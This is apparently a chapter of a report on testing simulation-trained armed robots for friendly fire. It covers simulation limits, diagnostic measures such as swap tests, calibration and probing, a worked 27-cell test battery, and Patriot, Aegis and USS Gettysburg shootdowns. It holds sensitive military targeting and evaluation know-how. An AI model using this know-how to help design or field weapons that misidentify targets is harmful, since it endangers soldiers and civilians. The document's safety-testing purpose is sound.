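### What simulated tests do well

Simulated testing is easiest to justify for situations that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage. A friendly vehicle with a broken transponder might come out of smoke during an enemy attack once in several months, and an army can't responsibly recreate that with live weapons and real crews. In a simulator, a tester can run the encounter 10,000 times with different distances, speeds and amounts of smoke to find out when the robot fires.

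Simulated tests can also be repeated exactly. If the robot fires on a friendly truck at the edge of a wood, the tester can replay the same moment with the truck on open ground. If the robot now holds fire, the trees were probably part of the cause. On a real training ground, the light, the dust and the truck's position would change between attempts.

Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours to test their nine programs on the real robot and less than a minute in simulation. A developer can therefore test every new version overnight and correct many faults before the first field trial. A simulated flight across the date line might have exposed the F-22 problem cheaply if anyone had thought to run one.

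Wood argues that the purpose of testing is to find dangerous behaviour, and that people shouldn't treat every failure as a reason to abandon a weapon. If they do, developers will have an incentive to avoid difficult tests or hide the results. This is a good argument for using difficult scenarios and being open about failures, but not for trusting a robot because it passed. Wood also says that testing military systems is never really complete, because opponents keep looking for new ways to undermine them.

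Some simulators predict very well which version of a robot will do best. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes one that generates video of what would happen after each action, instead of calculating it from programmed physics. Across eight robot-control policies, the simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a ranking based on real trials. The comparison took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

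A weapon's users also need to know how often it will fail, and a good ranking doesn't provide that. Suppose three robots make 1, 2 and 3 errors per 10,000 encounters in simulation, and 100, 200 and 300 in the field. The correlation is perfect, but the simulated error rates are a hundred times too low. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports a milder case with real robots. Simulation ranked the two policies correctly in eight of nine comparisons, but the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points.

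Simulated failures can be misleading too. One program that Kadian and colleagues tested scored 0.37 in simulation and 0.53 on the real robot, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards reaching the goal by a short route. But simulated tests are much better at revealing faults than at ruling them out, because a suspected fault is far easier to check than a claim that no fault exists. If a simulated robot fires on a friendly truck beside a wood, a tester can park a real truck beside a real wood, disable the robot's weapon and see how it labels the truck. To support the claim that the robot mislabels fewer than 1 friend in 10,000, the tester would still need about 30,000 field encounters with friends without a single error.

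## Which measurements can reveal the fault before deployment?

An army that can't stage 30,000 encounters with friendly vehicles can still look for what makes a robot mistake a friend for an enemy. A tester who suspects that a recogniser relies on woodland may be able to settle the question with a few hundred images, by hiding, moving or repainting a few tanks. The evidence on how well such measurements work comes from experiments with radar images and photographs, a video-game study and a general's account of one Air Force test. None of this work tested whether a weapon could tell friend from enemy.

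### Hiding the vehicle

A tester can black out the vehicle in every image and count how often the recogniser still gives the right label. If 80% of the test vehicles are hostile, always answering "hostile" scores 80%, so only a higher score would mean that the recogniser can tell friend from enemy by the surroundings. In the MSTAR radar images, the ground alone was enough to identify the vehicle type in 73.3% of cases. Shaya recommends reporting such a score next to any accuracy figure.

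As with MSTAR, retraining on blacked-out images shows only that the cue exists in the data. The tester can find out whether the finished recogniser uses the cue by showing it empty scenes. The simple recogniser from the road-and-woodland example would give an empty patch of woodland a 98% probability of being hostile.

This test misses any false cue that is hidden along with the vehicle. A recogniser that labels every muddy tank hostile would pass, because it would do no better than guessing once the tank is hidden.

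### Changing only the background or the marking

In a swap test, the tester shows the recogniser the same vehicle twice with one thing changed, and counts how often the label changes. For $n$ pairs of images $x_i$ and $x_i'$, the flip rate is

$$F = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')}{n}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the recogniser's label. Accuracy can hide flips. If moving 200 vehicles from road to woodland turns 12 right labels wrong and 12 wrong labels right, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate is 12%.

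Changing the background doesn't change which side a vehicle is on, so if the recogniser's answer flips between "friendly" and "hostile", at least one of the answers is wrong. Changes to markings are harder to judge because the developer may want the recogniser to use them, so the tester should write down the acceptable answers beforehand. If a friendly tank loses its identification panel, it is reasonable for the answer to change from "friendly" to "unknown". If the answer changes to "hostile", the recogniser is treating a missing panel as proof of an enemy. Putting a friendly panel on an enemy tank shows how easily the enemy could fool the robot.

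Editing an image can itself cause flips. As a control, the tester can cut out each vehicle and paste it back onto its original background. Any flips that still occur come from the editing.

Swap tests reveal only the cues that someone thinks to change. They can also expose a bad firing rule. If the tester keeps a vehicle's label as "friendly" but reverses its direction, a policy that has learned to shoot whatever approaches will change its decision.

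### Small changes of angle, range and weather

A recogniser that has learned a vehicle's shape should lose accuracy gradually as the view changes. A sharp drop suggests that the training images covered too few conditions.

The tester has to try changes in both directions. Shaya's networks trained at a depression angle of 45° identified 71.9% of vehicles at 30°, but only 41.6% at 60°, although both angles were 15° away. Training at more angles also doesn't guarantee better accuracy at a new one. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained on the same number of images, split between 15° and 30°, scored 63.9%.

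To test the effect of range, the tester can move the vehicle farther away in steps. As the panel and road wheels become hard to make out, the label should change to "unknown", not "hostile".

Weather can have an even larger effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images of land scenes, adding artificial cloud, blur and sensor noise at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, where cloud covered the whole scene. Motion blur at the middle level reduced it only to 66%. A network's rank on clear images barely predicted its rank under moderate sensor noise, so a developer who picks the network that does best on clear images may not have the best one for poor conditions.

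These tests miss a false cue that is equally visible in every condition. If all enemy tanks in the simulator carry extra fuel drums, a recogniser that relies on the drums can stay accurate at every angle in the test.

### Disagreement between trained copies

The developer can train several copies of a recogniser from different random starts and compare their labels. Two copies that give different labels for the same vehicle can't both be right. If pairs of copies disagree on a share $d$ of images, their average error rate $\bar{e}$ must satisfy

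$$\bar{e} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

Disagreement on 20% of images therefore means an average error rate of at least 10%. The tester doesn't need to know the vehicles' true sides, so this works on unlabelled field images.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 copies on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with random noise added. The researchers, from the US Navy, the US Air Force and a contractor, had used some real images to choose the amount of noise. The copies' accuracy, averaged over vehicle types, varied much more on real images:

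| Test images | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise | 87.7% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| Real, similar angles to training | 69.9% | 78.9% | 86.5% |
| Real, about 30° instead of about 15° | 10.5% | 53.9% | 95.6% |

The last row comes from only 114 images of two vehicle types, so its extremes are uncertain. Still, a developer who trained only one copy could have gotten almost any result at the steeper angle.

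Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because copies trained in the same simulator can all learn the same false cue.

### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Some software is designed to detect when an image is unlike the training data, so that the robot can hold fire. Rainey and colleagues tested one such detector. Their network turns each image into 256 numbers before assigning a label. The detector measures how far these numbers are from those of the nearest training image, and raises an alarm if that distance is greater than for 99% of reference images.

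The alarm flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. With vehicles, alarms were a poor guide to accuracy. One copy set off alarms on 92% of simulated images without added noise, yet identified 91% of them correctly. On real images at similar angles, it set off alarms on only 30% but identified 80% correctly. At the steeper angle, accuracy across the 50 copies had almost no correlation (0.02) with the share of images that raised no alarm.

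Individual alarms still had some value. On real images at familiar angles, the most accurate of four copies that the researchers examined closely was right 91.7% of the time when there was no alarm and 77.8% when there was one.

The detector can also miss objects that are entirely new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network learns only the features that separate its own labels. The researchers trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network had never needed to tell dogs from cats. Likewise, a recogniser trained only to separate Leopards from T-90s may treat a partner country's tank as an ordinary T-90.

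Other detectors raise an alarm when the recogniser's confidence in its label is low, so they miss high-confidence errors. A familiar background makes detection even harder, according to *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Both problems would arise if an unfamiliar allied tank appeared in the woodland where the simulator always put enemies.

### Calibration and the Air Force test

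A recogniser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{label is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Of 100 vehicles that it labels with 90% confidence, about 90 labels should be correct. To check this, the tester sorts the labels into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error:

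$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in group $b$ and $N$ is the total.

The best-known military example of poor calibration is the experimental US Air Force recogniser mentioned earlier. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the fullest account. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", he said, but its confidence was 90%.

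Someone who trusted that confidence would have expected about 10 errors in 100 answers, but there were about 75. Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, though he still wanted the Air Force to continue the work.

The figures are a general's spoken estimates, not published test results. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the angle may not explain the whole drop. The program's task was to detect missiles, not to identify which side they belonged to. Defense One doesn't report whether the program's training data included simulated images.

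Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a recogniser can tell the sides apart. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated by always giving the base rate. In the earlier example, a recogniser that gives all 100 T-72s a 70% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but can't separate the 30 friends from the 70 enemies.

### Why confidence stays high in new conditions

A recogniser's confidence depends on how strongly an image favours one label over the others, not on how much the image resembles the training data. Suppose a simple recogniser uses one feature, $x$, which is about −1 for friends and +1 for enemies in training, and calculates the probability of "hostile" as

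$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3x}}$$

The recogniser gives a typical enemy a 95% probability of being hostile. If glare on a friendly tank raises $x$ to 3, far beyond its value in any training image, the recogniser gives that tank a 99.99% probability of being hostile.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) offers another explanation: networks often use fine image detail as a shortcut to very confident answers, and new conditions mainly alter that detail. Lehmann and colleagues found a further possible cause in networks trained on satellite and aerial images. When cloud or noise spoiled the picture, the networks' internal signals changed relatively little, so there was less to lower their confidence. This is a correlation across networks and does not prove the cause.

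The networks Lehmann and colleagues tested had an average calibration error of under 4 percentage points on clear images. Under the heaviest cloud, the error ranged across networks from 32 to 82 points, and almost all of them were overconfident. Adjusting the confidence scores on clear images beforehand made practically no difference under cloud. Letting the networks skip the 10% of images they were least confident about also stopped helping as conditions worsened. A robot that answers "unknown" when its confidence is low could therefore lose that protection in the conditions where it makes the most mistakes.

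Not all networks behave this way. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image-recognition designs with three newer ones. The older designs became extremely overconfident on altered or difficult photographs. The newer ones were too cautious on familiar photographs, and their confidence mostly moved closer to their accuracy when conditions changed. On medical images, however, calibration depended more on the type of network than on its age. Adjusting the confidence scores to fit familiar images could also make calibration worse after a severe change.

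Averaging the outputs of several trained copies is one of the more reliable ways to improve calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks for eight tasks with real changes in conditions, such as new medical scanners or locations. Averaging improved calibration in both familiar and changed conditions. Many other gains in changed conditions came with worse calibration on familiar images, so a tester should measure both.

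### Near misses in exercises

In an exercise with the weapon disabled, a near miss is an encounter in which the robot nearly fires on a friend. To count near misses, the tester needs a log of every friendly encounter that records the label the robot assigned, its highest hostile score, where the weapon pointed and what prevented a shot. If only an operator's veto prevented the shot, the tester should count a full error, because the robot had already made the wrong decision.

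Suppose a robot fires when its hostile score for a vehicle exceeds 90%. In a test, it meets 500 friendly vehicles and never tries to fire, but its score passes 80% in 15 of the encounters. A record of shots would miss these 15 cases, but a tester can find them in a log of the scores. If 12 of them happened beside woodland, the next test should start there.

A near miss can also point to a faulty policy, for example if the robot turns its gun towards a vehicle it has labelled "friendly". Some faults give no early warning, because the hostile score for a friendly vehicle may jump straight from 2% to 99% when its crew puts up a new camouflage net.

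### Probing for "teammate"

A tester can also look inside the policy. In probing, the tester records the network's internal signals and trains a small, separate program, called a probe, to predict a fact from them. A common form is

$$P(\text{fact is true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of internal signals and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The network itself doesn't change. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the signals contain information about the fact.

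Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind probed agents that had learned to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams of two tried to take each other's flag and could "tag" opponents to send them back to base. The agents received only the screen image and game points, and trained for about 450,000 games.

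The researchers used 4.5 million game situations to test whether the agents' internal signals contained 200 yes-or-no facts, including "Did I see my teammate recently?" The signals contained many of them, although nobody had trained the agents to represent these facts. One artificial neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Early in training, this information was spread across many neurons.

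These signals show that the agents kept track of their teammates, but not that they would spare them. Tagging a teammate was not among the 13 events that could earn or cost points. An agent could use the same information to follow a teammate or to guard the base while the teammate attacked.

A network can also hold information that it never uses, such as information left over from an earlier stage of processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision networks that count objects. A probe could read the count very accurately from some signals, even though replacing those signals no longer affected the answer. Replacing other signals did change the answer, yet probes could read little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that in language models, too, many of the features a probe relied on did not drive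 behaviour.

A tester would have to change a combat policy's "teammate" signal to find out whether the policy uses it. The tester could take the internal signals from an encounter with a friend, insert them while the policy faces an enemy, and see whether it holds fire. If it still fires, those signals probably don't control firing in that situation.

The probe can also learn a shortcut. If friends in the simulator are always on roads, a probe for "teammate" can get a perfect score by detecting "road", so the tester must include friends in woodland. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another useful control, a second probe that receives only the raw observation. If it does equally well, the first probe may be working out the fact itself rather than reading it from the robot's network. Researchers have also begun to use probes on driving software,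 including its predictions about surrounding vehicles, as *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes.

### A battery of 27 tests

Suppose an army is testing an armed drone that fires when its estimated probability that a target is hostile passes 90%. Both sides use T-72 tanks. The tester marks the turret roof and both sides of one T-72 as friendly, marks them as enemy, or leaves them blank. The tester places the tank on a road, in a field or at the edge of a wood, and the drone views it from 15°, 30° or 45° below the horizontal. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or cells. The tester disables the weapon and keeps distance, light and engine temperature as constant as possible.

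Markings are the only evidence of allegiance here. The drone should hold fire on the friendly and unmarked tanks, and the background shouldn't matter. The table shows invented results that should worry the tester, with the probability of "hostile" in each cell:

| Marking | Background | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Road | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| Friendly | Field | 5% | 7% | 14% |
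| Friendly | Woodland | 71% | 84% | **94%** |
| None | Road | 40% | 42% | 51% |
| None | Field | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| None | Woodland | **93%** | **95%** | **98%** |
| Enemy | Road | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Enemy | Field | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Enemy | Woodland | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The drone makes the right decision in 23 of the 27 cells, or 85%. All four errors are in woodland, so testing only the other cells would reveal none of them.

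Tests that change one condition at a time would have missed the attack on the friendly tank. When the tank is on the road at 15°, changing only the location to woodland raises the score to 71%, and changing only the angle to 45° raises it to 9%. Neither score is high enough for the robot to fire, but making both changes raises the score to 94%, and it fires.

The tester should decide what counts as an alarm before seeing the results. Two reasonable rules would be to flag any friendly or unmarked cell above 90%, and to flag any change of background that moves the score by more than 20 points. Under the second rule, the friendly tank would set off an alarm even at 15°, where the drone doesn't fire.

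Other patterns would suggest other faults. High scores in all 27 cells would mean that the drone classifies targets by vehicle type and ignores markings. High scores in all nine unmarked cells, but not in the friendly ones, would mean that it treats a missing marking as proof of an enemy. If the friendly tank scored as hostile only at 45°, whatever the background, the likely cause would be too few steep views in training.

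The tester should repeat the battery with several tanks and several trained copies of the recogniser, because one odd picture can change a cell's result. Even then, nine friendly cells with no errors can't show that an error is rare. The battery also can't show the effect of anything that stays the same throughout, such as mud or the tank's direction of travel. Adding a factor with two settings, such as driving towards the drone or away from it, doubles the number of cells to 54. Five such factors would make 864, so the tester would have to choose which factors to vary, starting with any that the simulator always paired with one side.

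## What warnings preceded earlier friendly fire by automated weapons?

A tester who discovers that a robot fires on friends beside woodland still has to get someone to act on the result. The US military has faced this problem with two older automated weapons: Patriot, an Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and Aegis, a Navy system that tracks threats to a ship and helps its crew fire at them. Both classified targets using rules written by engineers, not a network trained on examples. Their accidents therefore show how organisations treat warnings that a weapon may attack the wrong target, but not how neural networks fail.

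### The British Tornado

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van. Its computer follows each moving object as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes.

Early on March 23, 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait, The Register (2004) reports. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to an accident summary by the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew's screen showed the second Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying directly towards them. Such missiles home in on radar signals. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation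 missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both airmen in the second Tornado died instantly.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the factors contributing to the shootdown included Patriot's wide criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, rules of engagement that weren't robust enough, and the failure of the Tornado's IFF. FlightGlobal reports that investigators suspected the IFF had lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working normally.

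The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The crew had little time to ask anyone, about a minute according to the British inquiry and less than 10 seconds according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the 2003 accidents for the Army. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting weapons to the people who use them.

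The Army had prepared its Patriots for heavy missile attacks that never came. In the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to figures Brookings cites from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. As in the supply road example, almost every contact was friendly. If every sortie passed one Patriot radar and the computer classified 1 aircraft in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real attacks. Almost a third of its alarms would then be friendly aircraft.

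### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby to allow a second check before any further shot. Standby kept the computer from firing even in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on April 2.

Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare to fire. But they were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

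Brookings cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that gives a different account, in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without independently checking the information. In Hawley's account, nobody gave a separate approval, and the launch crew probably didn't know they had fired at an aircraft. If Hawley is right, improving the control van's recognition of F/A-18s wouldn't have prevented the launch, because the crew was firing at a false track.

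### Two incidents in 11, or three in 12

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt. The battery's crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

This incident seems to explain why sources give different totals. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly fire. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, including the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot never fired. Neither percentage measures how often Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft, because both leave out the thousands that flew without a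 Patriot attacking them.

### Warnings before 2003

Patriot's automatic mode was a known risk from the start. Its control logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot used that logic in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to confuse. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

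That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots in automatic mode seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, caused by errors in classifying and identifying tracks. But no accident followed, and the Army's confidence in the automatic mode grew.

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defence. He urged the Army's system and training developers to be careful with automatic mode, but "got nowhere". After the 2003 accidents, a technical specialist on the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account. The paper was unpublished at the time, so few people could have acted on it.

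According to a 2003 Army briefing described by Government Executive, crews had positively identified too few aircraft in past exercises and tests in south-west Asia. Requests for identification had overloaded some aircraft transponders. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed communication problems when air defenders tried to tell friend from foe. In 1995, he reported that weapons used different message formats and different methods for matching their tracks.

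The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in training exercises. Ding quotes the board as saying it "remains puzzled" why this never led to a robust fix.

The most specific warning came from operational tests, in which soldiers use a weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat. According to Scharre, whom Ding quotes, these tests had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that later killed the Tornado's crew. The Army didn't correct the problem or cover it in operator training. Hawley also reports that a series of tests revealed classification errors that later software upgrades didn't fully fix.

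### The same errors in later tests

The Army upgraded Patriot's software after the war and tested the new version in 2006. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, reports that simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to it, such as lost tracks and broken network connections. Many of the problems crews had in 2003 also reappeared.

The Army accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question a classification. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), a new setting called Weapon Safe required operators to approve each engagement, without the drawbacks of leaving launchers on standby. But the article also quotes the Pentagon's test director, who said after a later test that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard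 provided.

In 2017, Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades. They were especially likely when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they hadn't seen or trained for. A test that follows its script can therefore miss these errors, much as a simulated battle without retreating friends can miss a faulty firing rule.

During the 2006 test, planners often rewrote or restricted events because the crews weren't ready for the original ones. Hawley calls the result a "hollow test", one that meets the requirement to hold a test but teaches little about the system. When crews are poorly prepared, evaluators also can't tell whether a failure was due to the weapon or the crew's lack of training.

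### Trials of Aegis that crews could predict

The Navy had a similar problem with Aegis. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 in the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The victims were civilians, so this wasn't friendly fire, but it was still a case of identifying a non-hostile aircraft as hostile.

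About three weeks later, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of weapons testing that covered Aegis. According to Ding, the review found that crews in the Aegis trials could work out the general direction, timing and type of the threats. Threats came only from a predictable area, and events such as aircraft leaving the test area signaled that an attack was about to start.

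A crew that knows an attack is coming can practise shooting quickly, but gets little practice at deciding whether an unexpected aircraft is a threat. More realistic trials might not have saved flight 655, because Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The auditors did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the disaster, so their criticism of the trials didn't depend on hindsight.

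### Why the warnings had so little effect

Patriot's developers assumed that operators would make up for the system's known classification errors. According to Hawley, nobody tested this assumption. Yet after 1991 the Patriot community's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", and operators' training consisted largely of routine drills.

Evaluators often dismissed poor human performance as an isolated training problem to be fixed later. Most of these problems were never fixed, partly because of how the Army divided responsibility. If a test revealed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to submit a plan to correct it, and the independent evaluator monitored progress. If it revealed a training fault, the evaluator could inform the commands in charge of training but believed it had no authority to make them respond.

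A bad test result can also threaten a weapon's release or funding. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release of the 2006 software on the promise of later fixes. Ding cites a Newsweek investigation which reported that the Navy couldn't risk failed trials of Aegis because Congress might stop paying for the programme. Testers in that position have a reason to choose easy tests, even if no one intends to hide a fault.

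Developers can also underestimate a warning because they misjudge how soldiers will use the weapon. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error had made the computer's tracking less precise over many hours of continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave the fix low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

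### USS Gettysburg

Most of the evidence on the Gettysburg comes from a heavily redacted investigation that the US Navy released on December 4, 2025. It describes how the Aegis cruiser fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea in December 2024. The ship's captain decided to shoot, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode fires by itself.

For weeks before USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, the ship had problems with its identification friend or foe (IFF) system and with Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members describing intermittent IFF faults, including outdated information on the display. Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group left these faults essentially unaddressed.

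The crew also had little recent practice with the aircraft it was supposed to protect. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its strike group, and had missed the planning for that night's air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen.

Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to the strikes with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew tracks threats, then took over without knowing that IFF was malfunctioning. Radar coverage was limited because the ship's helicopter was landing, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

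Crew members on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed on the Truman. They tagged two returning F/A-18s as "unknown", and the ship then misidentified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. The Gettysburg fired one missile at each. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a halt.

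The crew could have treated "unknown" as a reason to wait. But they didn't know that IFF was down, so the missing replies looked more suspicious than they were.

A senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF software fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and the crew's failure to challenge mistakes as causes, but doesn't mention IFF or software.

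### Operator error, complexity or late feedback

Militaries often blame the people closest to the shot. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Gettysburg's captain is easier to criticise. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also found people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. But blaming the captain doesn't explain why the IFF faults had gone unaddressed for weeks.

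The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. The theory fits the F/A-18 case best, because the false track, the standby procedure and the ambiguous order combined in a way that would have been hard to foresee. It fits the Tornado case less well, because tests had already revealed the classification error.

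Ding traces the accidents to how the software was developed. Contractors often build military software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, construction, testing and use. Operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. A Patriot operator consulted early might have pointed out that a crew with seconds to decide couldn't correct the computer's classification. Ding argues that even experienced crews would have struggled to do so, and that developers should therefore reduce the risk in the design.

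The Patriot evidence only partly supports this explanation. Late testing revealed the misclassification risk in time for the Army to at least warn the crews, but it didn't. Earlier feedback would have helped only if someone had been required to act on it. Ding compares three accidents with one success, a program for planning flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with its users, but it wasn't a weapon, and four cases can't show how much closer contact with users reduces accidents. The public version of the Gettysburg investigation establishes that software was faulty, but not whether late feedback caused the fault.

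### What people knew before the shot

Some warnings were available before each accident, while other facts became clear only afterwards:

| Case | Evidence available beforehand | Clear only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Auditors had learned that crews could predict test threats | The crew would report a climbing airliner as descending |
| Tornado, 2003 | Tests had shown that Patriot could classify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power while appearing to work |
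| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot had shot down the Tornado ten days earlier, and batteries still used automatic mode | An order to get ready would launch a missile at a false track, and it would find a friendly jet |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks | Other ships had the same IFF software problem |

The Navy has publicly described the wider IFF fault as something it discovered after the shootdown, though it may have had scattered reports from other ships earlier. Before the shootdown, some of the Gettysburg's crew knew that IFF was unreliable, but those on duty didn't know it had failed. Marine Corps Times reports that Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted misjudging the total risk from faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

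After an accident, the relevant warnings are easy to pick out. Before 2003, Patriot's managers would have received other test reports and complaints, and nobody has published a count of how many described problems that never caused an accident. Hawley says that specialists like him are very good at predicting what kinds of errors an automated system will make, but poor at predicting when or how often. The Army couldn't have known which aircraft a Patriot would hit, but it could have told the crews that the computer could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as its own tests had shown.

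## What checks exist beyond simulation, and how far do they go?

The tests that revealed Patriot's classification error used real equipment and real soldiers. A developer can bring a simulation-trained robot closer to those conditions in stages, by running its real hardware in a simulated scene, holding trials with real vehicles, sending it to the front with its weapon locked, and then letting it fire only at certain targets in a certain area. The evidence on these checks is mainly official rules, a survey of Pentagon projects, and the arguments of soldiers and analysts. The worked examples use invented numbers.

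### Real hardware in a simulated scene

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the robot's own computer, camera and motors run while a simulator supplies the scene. The simulator can show the scene on a screen in front of the camera or send signals straight to the computer.

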